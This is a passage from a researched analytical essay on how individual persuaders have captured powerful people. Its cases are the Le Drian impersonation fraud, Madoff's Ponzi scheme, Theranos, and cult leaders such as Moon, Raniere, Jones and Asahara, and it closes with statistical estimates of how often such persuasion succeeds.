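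The three known victims meet all the conditions for capture, though only briefly and for these payments. They treated the caller's word as decisive, would not have sent the money without it, and objected when they learned the truth. But they trusted the caller because they thought he was Le Drian, whom they had good reason to trust, and his influence depended on their never speaking to the real Le Drian.

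### Madoff's clients and their friends

The gang had to win over each victim separately. Madoff's clients did much of this work for him by recommending him to one another.

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing clients with money from new ones. He was easy to trust because he also owned a large, legitimate share-trading business and had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. He told clients he bought shares in big American companies and used options, contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, to limit both losses and gains. He made none of these trades, and his staff produced false statements to match the profits he wanted to report.

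Madoff's reported profits were steady rather than spectacular. In May 2001 the trade newsletter MAR/Hedge reported that Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff, had returned about 15 per cent a year and had lost money in only four of the previous 139 months. A cautious client might find steady returns more reassuring than a fund that doubled one year and halved the next.

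The fund's record should have alarmed someone who understood the strategy. The options would have made results less extreme, but the fund would still have tended to fall when the market fell, and American shares fall in more than a third of months. If we generously assume that an honest version of the fund would have lost money in only 15 per cent of months, and that each month was independent, the chance of four or fewer losing months out of 139 would be about 3 in a million.

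Madoff also made himself hard to invest with. New clients often needed an introduction from an existing one, and he turned some people away. This flattered those he accepted. It also discouraged them from asking questions, because he might return their money if they annoyed him, and they would lose what seemed to be their best investment.

Much of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds like Fairfield Sentry, which gave him their clients' money to manage. The firm behind Fairfield Sentry had about $7 billion with him by the end. It kept a fifth of the supposed profits, while Madoff charged only commissions on his supposed trades. Managers of such funds were better placed to investigate him than most of their clients were, but they stood to lose a large income if they found something wrong.

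Some clients did not know they were relying on Madoff. In 2009 New York's attorney general sued the financier Ezra Merkin, alleging that he had taken fees for managing money, much of it from charities, while secretly passing it to Madoff. A charity's trustees might have chosen Merkin because they knew him and because other charities had chosen him. They would have been relying on several people's trust, but all of it would have rested on one man whom none of them had investigated.

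Social proof misled Madoff's clients in another way too. People talk about an investment that is doing well, but a firm that examines a fund and decides against it has little reason to tell anyone, and might be sued if it did. A prospective client would therefore hear from several satisfied investors and from almost none of the people who had looked more carefully and left. Several firms had done so:

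- The French bank Société Générale sent a team to examine Madoff's business in 2003. They concluded that his strategy could not produce his returns, and the bank stopped doing business with his funds.
- Aksia, a firm that advises investors on hedge funds, told its clients to stay away. Among other things, it discovered that the auditor for this multibillion-dollar business was a tiny firm in a suburban office with one active accountant.
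- Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm famous for its mathematicians, had some money with Madoff indirectly. In 2003 its staff wrote to each other that his trading didn't add up. They cut the investment, but did not get rid of all of it at once.

Renaissance is an example of how strongly trust can influence people. Its skilled staff had already seen that something was wrong, but they still left some of the money where it was.

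### The checks that regulators didn't make

Many investors were reassured because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, had examined Madoff and found no fraud. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. He published his report in 2009 and testified to the Senate Banking Committee that September (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). The report's summary found that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints (reprinted in part in Hedge Fund Law Blog, *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*).

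Kotz counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He quickly decided that this was impossible, partly because too few of the relevant options existed for Madoff to be trading on the scale he claimed. Markopolos sent versions of his complaint to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about thirty warning signs. Another of the six was the set of Renaissance emails, which SEC examiners found during a routine inspection of that firm in 2004.

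The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations involving Madoff, but it never properly checked with anyone else whether his trades had happened. In 2004 its examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for records of his trading, then decided not to send it because going through the reply would take too long. In 2005 examiners asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said had gone through it. The institution replied that there had been no such activity, and the examiners assumed he had used a different one. In 2006 investigators learned that he had held no options on a date they had asked about, but they did not follow this up.

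The simplest check was to ask the Depository Trust Company, the central clearing house that keeps records of who holds American shares. According to Kotz's report, one feeder fund's statements for the end of January 2005 showed about $2.5 billion in shares. The clearing house's records for the same day showed Madoff holding less than $18 million worth, under 1 per cent of that amount. In 2006 investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house, but nobody followed it up. He later told Kotz that when they asked, he thought he was finished.

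Kotz found no evidence that Madoff had bribed anyone at the SEC, or that senior officials had protected him. The staff were often inexperienced, and some were impressed by him. They relied mainly on Madoff himself for information about the suspected fraud, and spent much of their time asking him to explain contradictions in his account. They were looking mostly for lesser offences, such as Madoff trading for himself ahead of his clients, and it did not occur to most of them that there might be no trades. This is close to what Levine's theory predicts, except that these staff had received written warnings and it was their job to be suspicious.

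The regulator's examinations made matters worse, because Madoff mentioned them when potential clients hesitated. Clients could reasonably suppose that the regulator had looked at his trading records, and those who did were less likely to look for themselves.

When the fraud collapsed, clients' latest statements showed balances of about $65 billion, money that had never existed. Clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of what they had deposited. The two figures differ so much because the balances included imaginary profits that had compounded for years. Someone who deposited $1 million and saw a reported gain of 10 per cent a year would have had a balance of about $5.6 million after 18 years, but would have lost only $1 million in deposits. Other clients had withdrawn more than they put in, so they had profited from later victims' money. The court-appointed trustee sued many of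 them and has recovered more than $14 billion for clients who lost money.

Few of the thousands of people who lost money in Madoff's fraud count as captured by him. Most had relied on friends, a feeder fund or the regulator, and many had never met him. The people he most likely captured are among the feeder-fund managers who believed him. René-Thierry Magon de la Villehuchet, a French aristocrat whose firm placed about $1.4 billion with Madoff, had also invested his family's money, so he evidently did not know it was a fraud. He killed himself less than two weeks after Madoff's arrest. Other managers may have had doubts and chosen not to pursue them. A manager who suspects a fraud and keeps collecting fees is closer to being bribed than captured.

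### Theranos and its investors

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She told investors that its machines could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 the company was worth $9 billion on paper.

In a March 2018 complaint, the SEC alleged that Holmes and Theranos's president, Ramesh Balwani, had raised more than $700 million through false or exaggerated claims. Theranos's own analyser could perform only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company sold, and it ran most of the others on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes had also claimed that the American military was using her technology in Afghanistan, which it never did, and that the company would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when it actually took in little more than $100,000. She settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations.

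A jury heard much of the same evidence at her criminal trial, and in January 2022 it convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on the charges concerning patients and could not agree on three others. The judge sentenced her to eleven years and three months in prison, which she began serving in May 2023. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025, and she has since asked President Trump to commute her sentence.

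In some of the most damaging evidence at the trial, Holmes admitted that she had put the logo of the drug company Pfizer on a favourable report that Theranos had written about itself. When Pfizer looked at the technology in 2008, its scientist found Holmes's answers evasive and advised against working with her. Investors who saw the logo thought that Pfizer's experts had approved of the technology, when they had rejected it.

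Few of the large investors were specialists. In his book *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, describes an early meeting at MedVenture Associates, a firm that invested in medical devices. The partners asked Holmes detailed questions about her technology. She couldn't answer them and walked out. Google's venture capital arm found a problem that several billionaires had missed. It turned Theranos down after sending an employee to one of the company's testing centres at a Walgreens pharmacy, where staff wanted to take an ordinary sample from a vein instead of the promised drop from a finger.

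Expertise and an easy check were not always enough, though. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with healthcare experience, invested about $96 million in Theranos in 2014. One of its managers, Brian Grossman, testified that he had also gone to a Walgreens for a test and had blood drawn from a vein, but he accepted Theranos's explanation. Walgreens had hired a laboratory consultant, who became suspicious when Theranos wouldn't let him see its laboratory. Walgreens executives went ahead anyway, partly because they feared a rival pharmacy chain would get the deal otherwise.

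The family of Betsy DeVos, who later became education secretary, invested $100 million in Theranos, twice what it had first planned. Lisa Peterson, who helped manage the family's money, testified that she did not hire outside experts or call Walgreens. Holmes had offered the investment to a small number of rich families, and Peterson worried that Holmes would withdraw the invitation if the family checked too much. Madoff's clients had kept quiet because they had a similar fear of being excluded.

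### What the Theranos board could decide

Few of Theranos's directors knew anything about blood tests, although they looked like people who would notice if something was wrong. They included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, William Perry, and James Mattis, a retired general who later became defence secretary. Some directors did have medical knowledge, such as Bill Frist, a surgeon and former senator, but surgeons do not normally have to judge whether a laboratory machine is accurate.

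The directors had little formal power in any case. In December 2013 Holmes changed the company's shares so that each of her own carried 100 votes, which gave her more than 99 per cent of the votes. After that, the board could not dismiss her or block her plans. One director later testified that the board never voted, because Holmes would do what she wanted anyway. The directors could still have demanded independent tests, resigned or warned investors.

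An earlier board had the power to remove Holmes and nearly did. Carreyrou recounts that in 2008 two senior employees told the directors that she had been exaggerating the company's expected revenue. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her, but after about two hours of talking she had persuaded them to let her stay. Like Tsar Nicholas with his interior minister, the directors had made their decision before the persuasion began, so there is unusually good evidence that Holmes changed it. It is less clear that she had captured them, because they had heard the case against her from two other people, and she won them over partly by admitting to some faults and promising to change.

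The famous people on Theranos's board in 2013 mattered more as endorsers than as decision-makers. Kissinger told his lawyer, Daniel Mosley, about the company. Mosley invested about $6 million of his own and introduced the company to several of the rich families that invested much more. These families had good reason to think that someone like Kissinger or Mattis would not lend his name to a fraud. But Mattis's presence on the board showed only that Holmes had convinced him. He had invested $85,000 of his own money, and he testified that after the first critical articles appeared in 2015 he no longer knew what to believe about the company.

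An endorser can himself be captured, and Shultz is the strongest example. He joined the Theranos board in 2011 and helped to recruit several of its other well-known members. His grandson Tyler worked in the company's laboratory, saw that its machines were giving unreliable results, and told his grandfather in 2014. Shultz believed Holmes instead, although he had been the United States' chief diplomat during the last years of the Cold War and had plenty of practice at dealing with people who might be lying to him. He kept supporting her for more than a year, while Tyler paid lawyers to defend him against the company. Shultz later said he was proud of how his grandson had behaved, which suggests that he regretted trusting Holmes.

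## Cult leaders and their powerful followers

Cult leaders depend on the kind of loyalty that George Shultz showed Elizabeth Holmes, and some have kept it for decades. They would be a serious danger if they could win it from people who already controlled governments or fortunes, but most research on cult recruitment is about young people with little power.

Scholars disagree about whether to call these groups "cults", but the choice of word doesn't affect whether a leader has captured anyone. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, note that scholars who prefer "new religious movement" tend to view the groups more favourably.

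### How commitment grows

In the 1970s the Unification Church, founded by the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon, became notorious in the West for recruiting students and young professionals. Outsiders called its members Moonies. Recruiters typically invited people to a meal or a talk, then to a weekend workshop. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984) describes how members lavished affection on guests, never left them alone, gave them no time to think and withheld important facts about the church. Among American members, 18 per cent said they learned whose church it was only after joining.

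The group's requests grew step by step. An article in The New York Review of Books describes how Chris Edwards, a graduate who had loved Kant and Hegel at college, went from his first dinner with the group to full-time membership in barely six weeks. In the fourth week he promised the group his "100 percent", and he was soon teaching newcomers.

Some experiments suggest that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. One explanation is that people work out what they believe partly from what they have done, so someone who has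 given up a weekend to hear about the Messiah may conclude that the subject matters to him.

Recruits hear less from people who might object. The only cards Edwards could send home had clowns and puppies on them, and when he phoned, another member listened in. The Duke of Lerma did something similar when he moved the Spanish court away from the king's grandmother. Groups can also stop recruits from comparing doubts. At one American training centre, newcomers were supposed to confide only in assigned "buddies", who were all long-standing members. Five newcomers began meeting secretly at night to smoke and talk, and within days they were openly refusing to cooperate.

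Leaving also becomes more expensive. A full-time member may have dropped out of university, lost touch with her old friends and married someone Moon chose for her. She will stay as long as

B > O − X

where B is the value she puts on life in the group, O is the value she puts on life outside, and X is the cost of leaving. Suppose B is 40, O is 60 and X is 10. She leaves, because 40 is less than 50. If X has risen to 30 by the time she has doubts, she stays, although she likes the group no better. A leader can therefore keep a follower he no longer persuades. She then resembles the blackmailed minister more than the captured one, because she knows why she is staying.

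People born into a group can find it especially hard to leave. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* describes interviews in which many said they had put off leaving to avoid breaking with their parents. A former Unification Church member told LAist that people who left "fell off the face of the earth". Still, the sociologist Eileen Barker found that a large majority of the first group born into that church eventually left.

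Recruiting people and keeping them are therefore different problems. Affection and concealment may lead someone to join without keeping her there for ten years, while isolation can keep someone who joined for ordinary reasons. Researchers have much better figures on recruitment than on retention.

### The workshop studies

Barker began studying the Unification Church after one of its members complained that another sociologist was relying on the press and a disaffected former member. She spent about two years negotiating access. She insisted on independent funding, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. Many interviews lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers records that her questionnaires also covered 217 people who had attended workshops, which let her compare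 them with members.

Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, describes tracking more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years, so fewer than 5 per cent of the original group remained. Other accounts of her results are consistent with this, though they measure membership at different times. Sexton reports that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were still full-time members after two years, while Wikipedia's article *The Making of a Moonie* quotes 5 per cent after one year.

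These guests were unusually promising because they had already decided that the church might have something worthwhile to offer (Barker, 2003, *And the Wisdom to Know the Difference?*). Of everyone who visited one of its centres even once, fewer than 1 in 200 were members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a similar study of 104 American workshop guests in 1980. He found that 71 per cent left after two days and 9 per cent eventually joined. The rest stayed for a while before dropping out, and they had stronger ties to people outside the group than the joiners did.

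That result suggests friends and relatives can keep someone from joining even after the group has begun to win them over. But only about nine people joined and about 21 dropped out late, so a few different answers could have changed the comparison. Galanter's study was also observational, and the joiners may already have been looking for a new life, which would explain both their weak ties and their decision to join.

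### What 4 per cent says about brainwashing

Barker concluded that the Moonies' techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, because nine in ten people who went through a workshop did not join and most of the others soon left. In the 1970s newspapers and worried parents often said that cults used almost irresistible techniques of mind control, and some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. Barker reasoned that if the techniques were that powerful, nearly everyone who went through a workshop would have become a Moonie.

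Barker then compared people who joined with people who didn't. By her measures, the joiners were not especially weak or suggestible. When she asked what ideals they had held before meeting the church, the answer that best set them apart was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) adds that the church's religious teaching attracted many of them, which outsiders tended to overlook. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, likewise describes most recruits as seekers who used these groups to change themselves. He also notes that the groups were poor at keeping members. More than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end.

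Barker's critics thought 4 per cent was remarkable for such brief contact. They compared it with the rallies of the evangelist Billy Graham, where about 1 per cent of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ and then went home to their families and jobs. The Moonies who stayed gave up their jobs and became full-time missionaries.

The comparison is a little unfair to Graham, because a workshop guest had probably shown more interest than the average person in a stadium. It also counts everything that happened over the next two years, including longer workshops and months of living with other members, as an effect of the first weekend. But the critics are right that the effect was large for the few who stayed, about four guests in 100, whose lives changed completely. Hardly anyone in London would have become a full-time follower of Moon without meeting his followers, so in Dahl's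 notation p₂ was close to zero and M was close to 0.04 at two years.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by brainwashing. Barker tested whether it was nearly irresistible, and there is strong evidence that it isn't. The critics replied that no responsible expert had ever claimed it worked on everyone, and that a method can still be brainwashing if it fails on most people. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but if no failure rate could count against the theory, we can't use it to judge how much control a cult leader has.

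The sociologists Stephen Kent and Benjamin Zablocki reply more convincingly that brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members. Barker's 90 per cent has little bearing on this claim, because those people went home before the group could do much to keep them. Zablocki proposed studying the cost of leaving. In principle, a researcher could ask a member each year how much money it would take to get her to leave, and see whether the amount rose.

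The number of joiners who later left is more relevant, and suggests that the methods for keeping people often failed too. About 60 per cent of Barker's joiners left within two years. Another British estimate put the figure at three-quarters within one year. In that research, people mostly said they left because of exhaustion, poor food, constant fund-raising, guilt and resentment of their leaders' comforts, rather than a change of belief.

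The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Richardson notes that later brainwashing theories drew on classic studies of Chinese "thought reform" from the 1950s and early 1960s that used tiny samples: Robert Lifton interviewed 40 people, and Edgar Schein's original work covered 15. According to Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986), supporters of the brainwashing theory also relied heavily on former members who had been through deprogramming, and who condemned their old groups more harshly than people who had left on their own.

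Scholars who were friendlier to the groups had their own biases. Some accepted the groups' hospitality at conferences, and Kent and Lindquist cite concerns about undisclosed payments. Scholars on both sides appeared as expert witnesses in court. In 1995 Barker admitted that social scientists had sometimes withheld damaging information about these movements for fear that it would help justify deprogramming. But her count of workshop guests is harder to bias than an interview, and Galanter's similar result makes it more believable.

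### NXIVM and the Bronfman sisters

A cult's usual recruiting method would be hard to use on a serving minister, because she can't disappear for three weeks and her staff, family and political opponents would soon notice if she stopped returning calls. A rich heir can have as much money as a minister's department without having a job where people would notice her absence.

Sara and Clare Bronfman were in their twenties when they started taking courses with NXIVM, a self-improvement company near Albany, New York, that Keith Raniere co-founded in 1998. Their father was Edgar Bronfman Sr., the billionaire former chairman of the drinks company Seagram. The sisters held no public office and did not run Seagram, but they could commit very large sums, so they count as decision-makers.

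They committed as much as $150 million of it to Raniere, according to press reports in 2010, including about $66 million to cover his losing trades in commodities. They also paid for lawsuits against NXIVM's critics. Their money and connections made the company look more respectable, and in 2009 they helped bring the Dalai Lama to speak in Albany, where he appeared on stage with Raniere.

Edgar Bronfman had taken a NXIVM course, but in 2003 he told Forbes, "I think it's a cult." The sisters sided with Raniere. According to Barbara Bouchey, their former financial planner, Raniere blamed his trading losses on their father, whom he accused of manipulating the market against him. If she is right, Raniere used their father, the person best placed to warn them, as a reason for them to keep paying.

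The sisters clearly deferred to Raniere on these matters, and without his influence they would have had no plausible reason to cover a stranger's trading losses. It is less clear whether they would object if they learned the facts. In 2019 a jury convicted Raniere of crimes including sex trafficking and forced labour, after hearing about a secret group in which women were branded with his initials. Clare pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, including concealing and harbouring illegal immigrants for financial gain, and was sentenced in 2020 to 81 months in prison. Before her sentencing she wrote to the judge that Raniere and NXIVM had greatly changed her life for the better, and she refused to disown him.

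Some people will read that letter as proof that she got what she wanted, and others as proof of how thoroughly Raniere had captured her. One test is what she would have said before her first course. As a young show jumper who had never heard of him, she would surely have objected to a plan to spend tens of millions of dollars on his bad trades. By that test she was captured, and NXIVM is the best of these three examples of a cult leader capturing someone who was already powerful. But her power was inherited money, which she could spend without persuading a board, a parliament or a finance department.

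### The Peoples Temple and San Francisco politicians

Jim Jones, an American preacher, had more followers than Raniere and much better political connections. His Peoples Temple moved to California in the 1960s and later made San Francisco its headquarters. Jones could send hundreds of disciplined volunteers to a campaign or a rally. The Temple campaigned for George Moscone, who was elected mayor in December 1975 by fewer than 5,000 votes. In 1976 Moscone put Jones on the city's housing commission, which Jones soon chaired.

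When a magazine published former members' accounts of beatings and faked healings in the summer of 1977, Moscone declined to investigate. By then Jones had left for Jonestown, the settlement his followers had built in the jungle of Guyana. In February 1978 Harvey Milk, a member of San Francisco's governing board, still defended Jones in a letter to President Jimmy Carter, calling Jones "a man of the highest character".

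These men held power before they dealt with Jones, and he got real decisions out of them. Moscone made an ordinary political bargain, giving Jones the housing post in return for votes and volunteers. He would hardly have given it to a preacher with no following. There is no sign that Jones's advice outweighed everything else Moscone heard, on housing or any other subject. But Jones was hiding something terrible. After the deaths at Jonestown, Moscone said that if Jones had been planning something sinister, they had all been taken in, so he probably would have objected if he had known more.

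Timothy Stoen comes much closer to capture. He had been a prosecutor before he joined the Temple, where he became Jones's chief legal adviser. In 1972 he signed a statement, which he later disowned, that he had asked Jones to father a child with Stoen's wife. While still a Temple member, he then joined the San Francisco district attorney's office and led a unit that investigated election fraud. Critics later suspected him of protecting the Temple in that job, but nobody proved it. He left the Temple in 1977 and became one of Jones's most determined opponents. His public power was modest, and his most damaging known decision, signing the 1972 statement, was a private one. The statement helped Jones keep the boy, who died at Jonestown.

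The politicians' support probably mattered most as social proof, like the famous names on the Theranos board. Relatives who complained about the Temple had to explain why so many important people were wrong about it. The Unification Church similarly sought respectability by inviting Nobel laureates to its conferences.

On 18 November 1978 Temple gunmen killed Congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate Jonestown, and four other people as they were leaving. Jones and more than 900 of his followers died within hours, most of them from cyanide. Nearly 300 were under 17, and Barker notes that the babies had the poison squirted into their mouths, so not all the deaths were suicides. The Temple was unusual among these groups in having many poor members. Few of the dead had ever held power, and by then they were living in a remote settlement with armed guards and no easy way out.

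### Aum Shinrikyo and its scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that grew out of a yoga class Shoko Asahara started in the 1980s, seems at first the most alarming of the three because its members made nerve gas. Barker notes in *New Religious Movements* that it appealed disproportionately to young, well-educated people. Among its members, Masami Tsuchiya had studied organic chemistry at graduate level, Seiichi Endo had trained in virology, and Hideo Murai had a degree in astrophysics and had worked for a steel company. Ikuo Hayashi, who was older than most of them, was a heart surgeon with a senior post at a government hospital.

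They had rare skills but hardly any power. A graduate student in chemistry can't have a factory built. Even Hayashi had authority only within his hospital, and he gave it up when he joined. Asahara supplied the laboratories, staff and money, and much of the money came from other members' savings. He also gave his most trusted followers the titles of ministers in an imaginary government.

With those resources, Tsuchiya and his colleagues made sarin. Aum released it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Hayashi was one of the five men who punctured bags of sarin on the trains. Probably none of them would have done this without Asahara. Hayashi later confessed and expressed deep remorse, which suggests that Asahara had captured him in the full sense, though other members stayed loyal to Asahara even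 in court.

Lerma rose at court by finding a future king and winning his trust, whereas Asahara first won the trust of people who controlled very little and then made them powerful. Asahara's approach was probably easier, because he could choose from everyone who came to him and replace anyone who resisted. It was also slow and conspicuous. Aum needed years, thousands of members and a chemical plant at the foot of Mount Fuji, and its neighbours complained about the smell months before the subway attack.

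Asahara had also tried to win power in Japan by persuading voters. In February 1990 he and 24 of his followers stood for parliament, some of them campaigning in papier-mâché masks of his face. All 25 lost, and Asahara got fewer than 2,000 votes.

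## How often one persuader succeeds

Shoko Asahara persuaded a heart surgeon to release nerve gas on a train, but he couldn't persuade 2,000 people to vote for him. How successful he was depends on what we count, and the same is true of persuaders in general. Someone who asks how often they succeed could mean any of three things:

- What share of decision-makers does a persuader ever capture?
- What share of attempts succeed?
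- How often can the same persuader do it again, with someone unconnected to the first victim?

The answers can be very different. Suppose 1,000 swindlers each approach the same ten ministers, and every minister eventually falls for one of them. Still, only 1 attempt in 1,000 has succeeded, and perhaps no swindler has succeeded twice.

### How many rulers had a favourite

Nobody seems to have systematically counted the rulers who had favourites, although Jean Bérenger called for a European inquiry into the subject in 1974. In their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on seventeenth-century favourites, Borrego, González Cuerva and Mrozek Eliszezynski describe many studies since then, but these mostly concern particular people and courts. Duindam's comparison of European and Asian courts doesn't include a count either.

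The nearest thing to a count of how often one persuader succeeds is the dataset behind *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025), an economic study of European monarchs. It covers 366 reigns in 13 states, from Hugh Capet of France, who took the throne in 987, to Paul of Russia, whose reign ended in 1801. The supplement lists the information recorded for each reign, which includes whether the ruler was tall, how many children he had and whether he was murdered, but not whether he had a favourite.

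Adding that would be harder than it sounds. The study uses the ability grades that the biologist Frederick Adams Woods gave rulers in 1913. When a research assistant graded 171 of the same rulers from encyclopedias, the new grades matched Woods's exactly for 98 rulers and were the opposite for 20. Judging from the historians' argument about Lord Burghley, people would disagree about favourites at least as often.

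The dataset includes 65 regencies, nearly a fifth of the total. In a regency someone else governs, usually because the monarch is a child. A regent who governs for a young child hasn't captured the monarch, because the child would not otherwise have been making the decisions.

Ottinger and Voigtländer's main finding, that states did better under abler monarchs, is indirect evidence about capture. To check that ability was the cause, they used inbreeding in royal families, which made some heirs less able for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. A typical difference in ability (one standard deviation) changed a state's territory by about 16 per cent over a reign. If favourites had usually made the important decisions regardless of who ruled, the monarch's own ability should have mattered less. But able monarchs may have chosen better favourites or been harder to fool, so weaker ones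 may still have been captured often.

No proper count is available, but a small tally shows what one would involve. Five Habsburg kings ruled Spain between 1516 and 1700. A reign counts if historians conventionally name a valido (royal favourite) who held power for at least a year of it.

| King | Reign | Conventional validos | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles I | 1516–1556 | None | No |
| Philip II | 1556–1598 | None | No |
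| Philip III | 1598–1621 | Lerma, then his son Uceda | Yes |
| Philip IV | 1621–1665 | Olivares, then his nephew Luis de Haro | Yes |
| Charles II | 1665–1700 | Juan Everardo Nithard, Fernando de Valenzuela | Yes |

The result is three out of five, but a slightly different rule would change it. Charles II became king at four, and Nithard and Valenzuela were favourites of his mother, Mariana, who was regent. If the king has to choose the favourite himself, they don't count and the total falls to two, unless we count one of Charles's later ministers. A looser rule could raise the total to five, because the nobleman Guillaume de Croÿ dominated the government while Charles I was a teenager, and Philip II relied heavily on Cristóbal de Moura in his last years.

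Counting years gives a lower figure. Validos held power almost continuously from September 1598 to November 1661. That is 63 of the dynasty's 184 years, or about a third. Nithard and Valenzuela would add a few more years.

Both figures fit Patrick Collinson's impression that one person commonly dominated a government in this period, but neither is strong evidence for it. Three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent, even if the five kings were a random sample of European rulers. They are not a random sample, since Spain is famous for its validos. The cases are also not independent, because Philip IV grew up at a court where his father relied on Lerma, and Olivares copied Lerma's methods.

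The tally is also a much better measure of delegation than of capture. Orders and appointments show who ran the government, but not whether the king would have decided differently or objected to what his favourite hid from him. Philip III would be counted the same way if Lerma had told him everything. Like Bérenger, Borrego and colleagues attribute the rise of favourites mainly to the growth of government, and they describe the kings as choosing them more or less voluntarily. On that account, most of the three out of five is delegation. The best evidence of capture in any of these reigns is still a single decision, the court's move to Valladolid.

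A tally of ministers can also miss captures by other advisers. For more than twenty years Philip IV exchanged letters with a nun, María de Ágreda, who advised him on government as well as prayer. There is no good reason to think she captured him, but if she had, the table would not show it.

### How many attempts succeed

The fraud that impersonated the French defence minister Jean-Yves Le Drian is more useful here, because the reports include the people who refused as well as those who paid. The gang approached about 150 people and had three known victims, a success rate of about 2 per cent. Euronews and Free Malaysia Today give the same figures, probably from the same source.

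With only three victims, luck could have affected the rate a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. If the gang's true chance with each target had been below that range, it would have had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of getting three or more victims, and if the true chance had been above the range, it would have been equally unlikely to get three or fewer.

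The interval accounts for chance but not for counting mistakes. If three more people paid but were too embarrassed to admit it, the rate was 4 per cent. If instead half the targets hung up before the caller asked for money, the rate among those who heard the whole story was also 4 per cent.

These figures are estimates of the named-target rate, the chance that a persuader succeeds with one particular person chosen in advance. The any-target rate is the chance of succeeding with at least one person out of many. If p is the chance with each target, n is the number of targets, and each target's response is independent of the others', the any-target rate is

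1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50 targets has a 2 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 64 per cent. If each target's chance is 4 per cent, the chance that at least one gives in rises to 87 per cent.

| Chance with one named target | Chance with at least one of 50 | Targets needed for an even chance |
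|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 18% | 173 |
| 2% | 64% | 35 |
| 4% | 87% | 17 |
| 5.7% | 95% | 12 |

The rate that matters depends on what the persuader wants. A thief doesn't care whose money he gets, so he can keep calling until someone pays. Someone who wants to change Gabon's foreign policy has to persuade Gabon's president, and persuading any of 49 other rich and powerful people wouldn't help him. If he needs two particular people to agree and has a 2 per cent chance with each, his chance of persuading both is 1 in 2,500.

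Success rates probably also varied widely around the 2 per cent average, depending on the target. The Irish Times lists African heads of state, bank directors and art dealers among the people the gang approached, and there is no report of a head of state paying. How much this shows about heads of state depends on how many the gang called. If it called 20 and none paid, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

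The formula also assumes that targets don't affect one another. In practice someone who sees through a fraud may warn other people. Suppose that each person who refuses has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that stops the fraud altogether. The chance that the gang finds a victim before anyone raises the alarm, however many people it is willing to call, is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

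With 50 targets, the chance of persuading at least one is 28 per cent instead of 64, and calling hundreds more adds only one percentage point. Warnings this effective would remove most of the advantage of trying many people.

The fake minister evidently didn't face warnings like that. If there had been a 5 per cent chance of a decisive alarm after each refusal, the caller would have had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting through 147 refusals. Either very few targets told anyone who could act, or the people they told couldn't stop the calls. The targets were spread over 40 countries, and most had no reason to talk to one another. The caller had also told them the matter was secret, which may have kept some quiet even after they refused.

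Targets can also influence one another in the persuader's favour. Bernard Madoff's clients recommended him to their friends, so each success made the next one easier. Counting a thousand such clients as a thousand separate successes would therefore be misleading.

Another rate comes from an earlier fraud by Gilbert Chikli, whom a Paris court convicted of running the Le Drian scheme. In 2005 and 2006 he phoned employees of banks and large companies, pretending to be their chief executive or an intelligence agent. The Local reports that he targeted 33 businesses and that the consulting firm Accenture lost €5.9 million. CBS News describes two other successes, in which a bank employee passed a bag of cash under the partition of a restaurant toilet and someone at HSBC sent money after a call.

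That makes at least three successes in 33, or 9 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 24 per cent. The rate may be higher than in the Le Drian fraud because employees are used to obeying their chief executive. One employee said in court that Chikli had talked about terrorist attacks and confidentiality, and that "he isolates you". She was also under pressure at work and wanted to do things properly. But this is weaker evidence about powerful people, because a bank employee with access to cash is not a decision-maker in the same sense as a minister.

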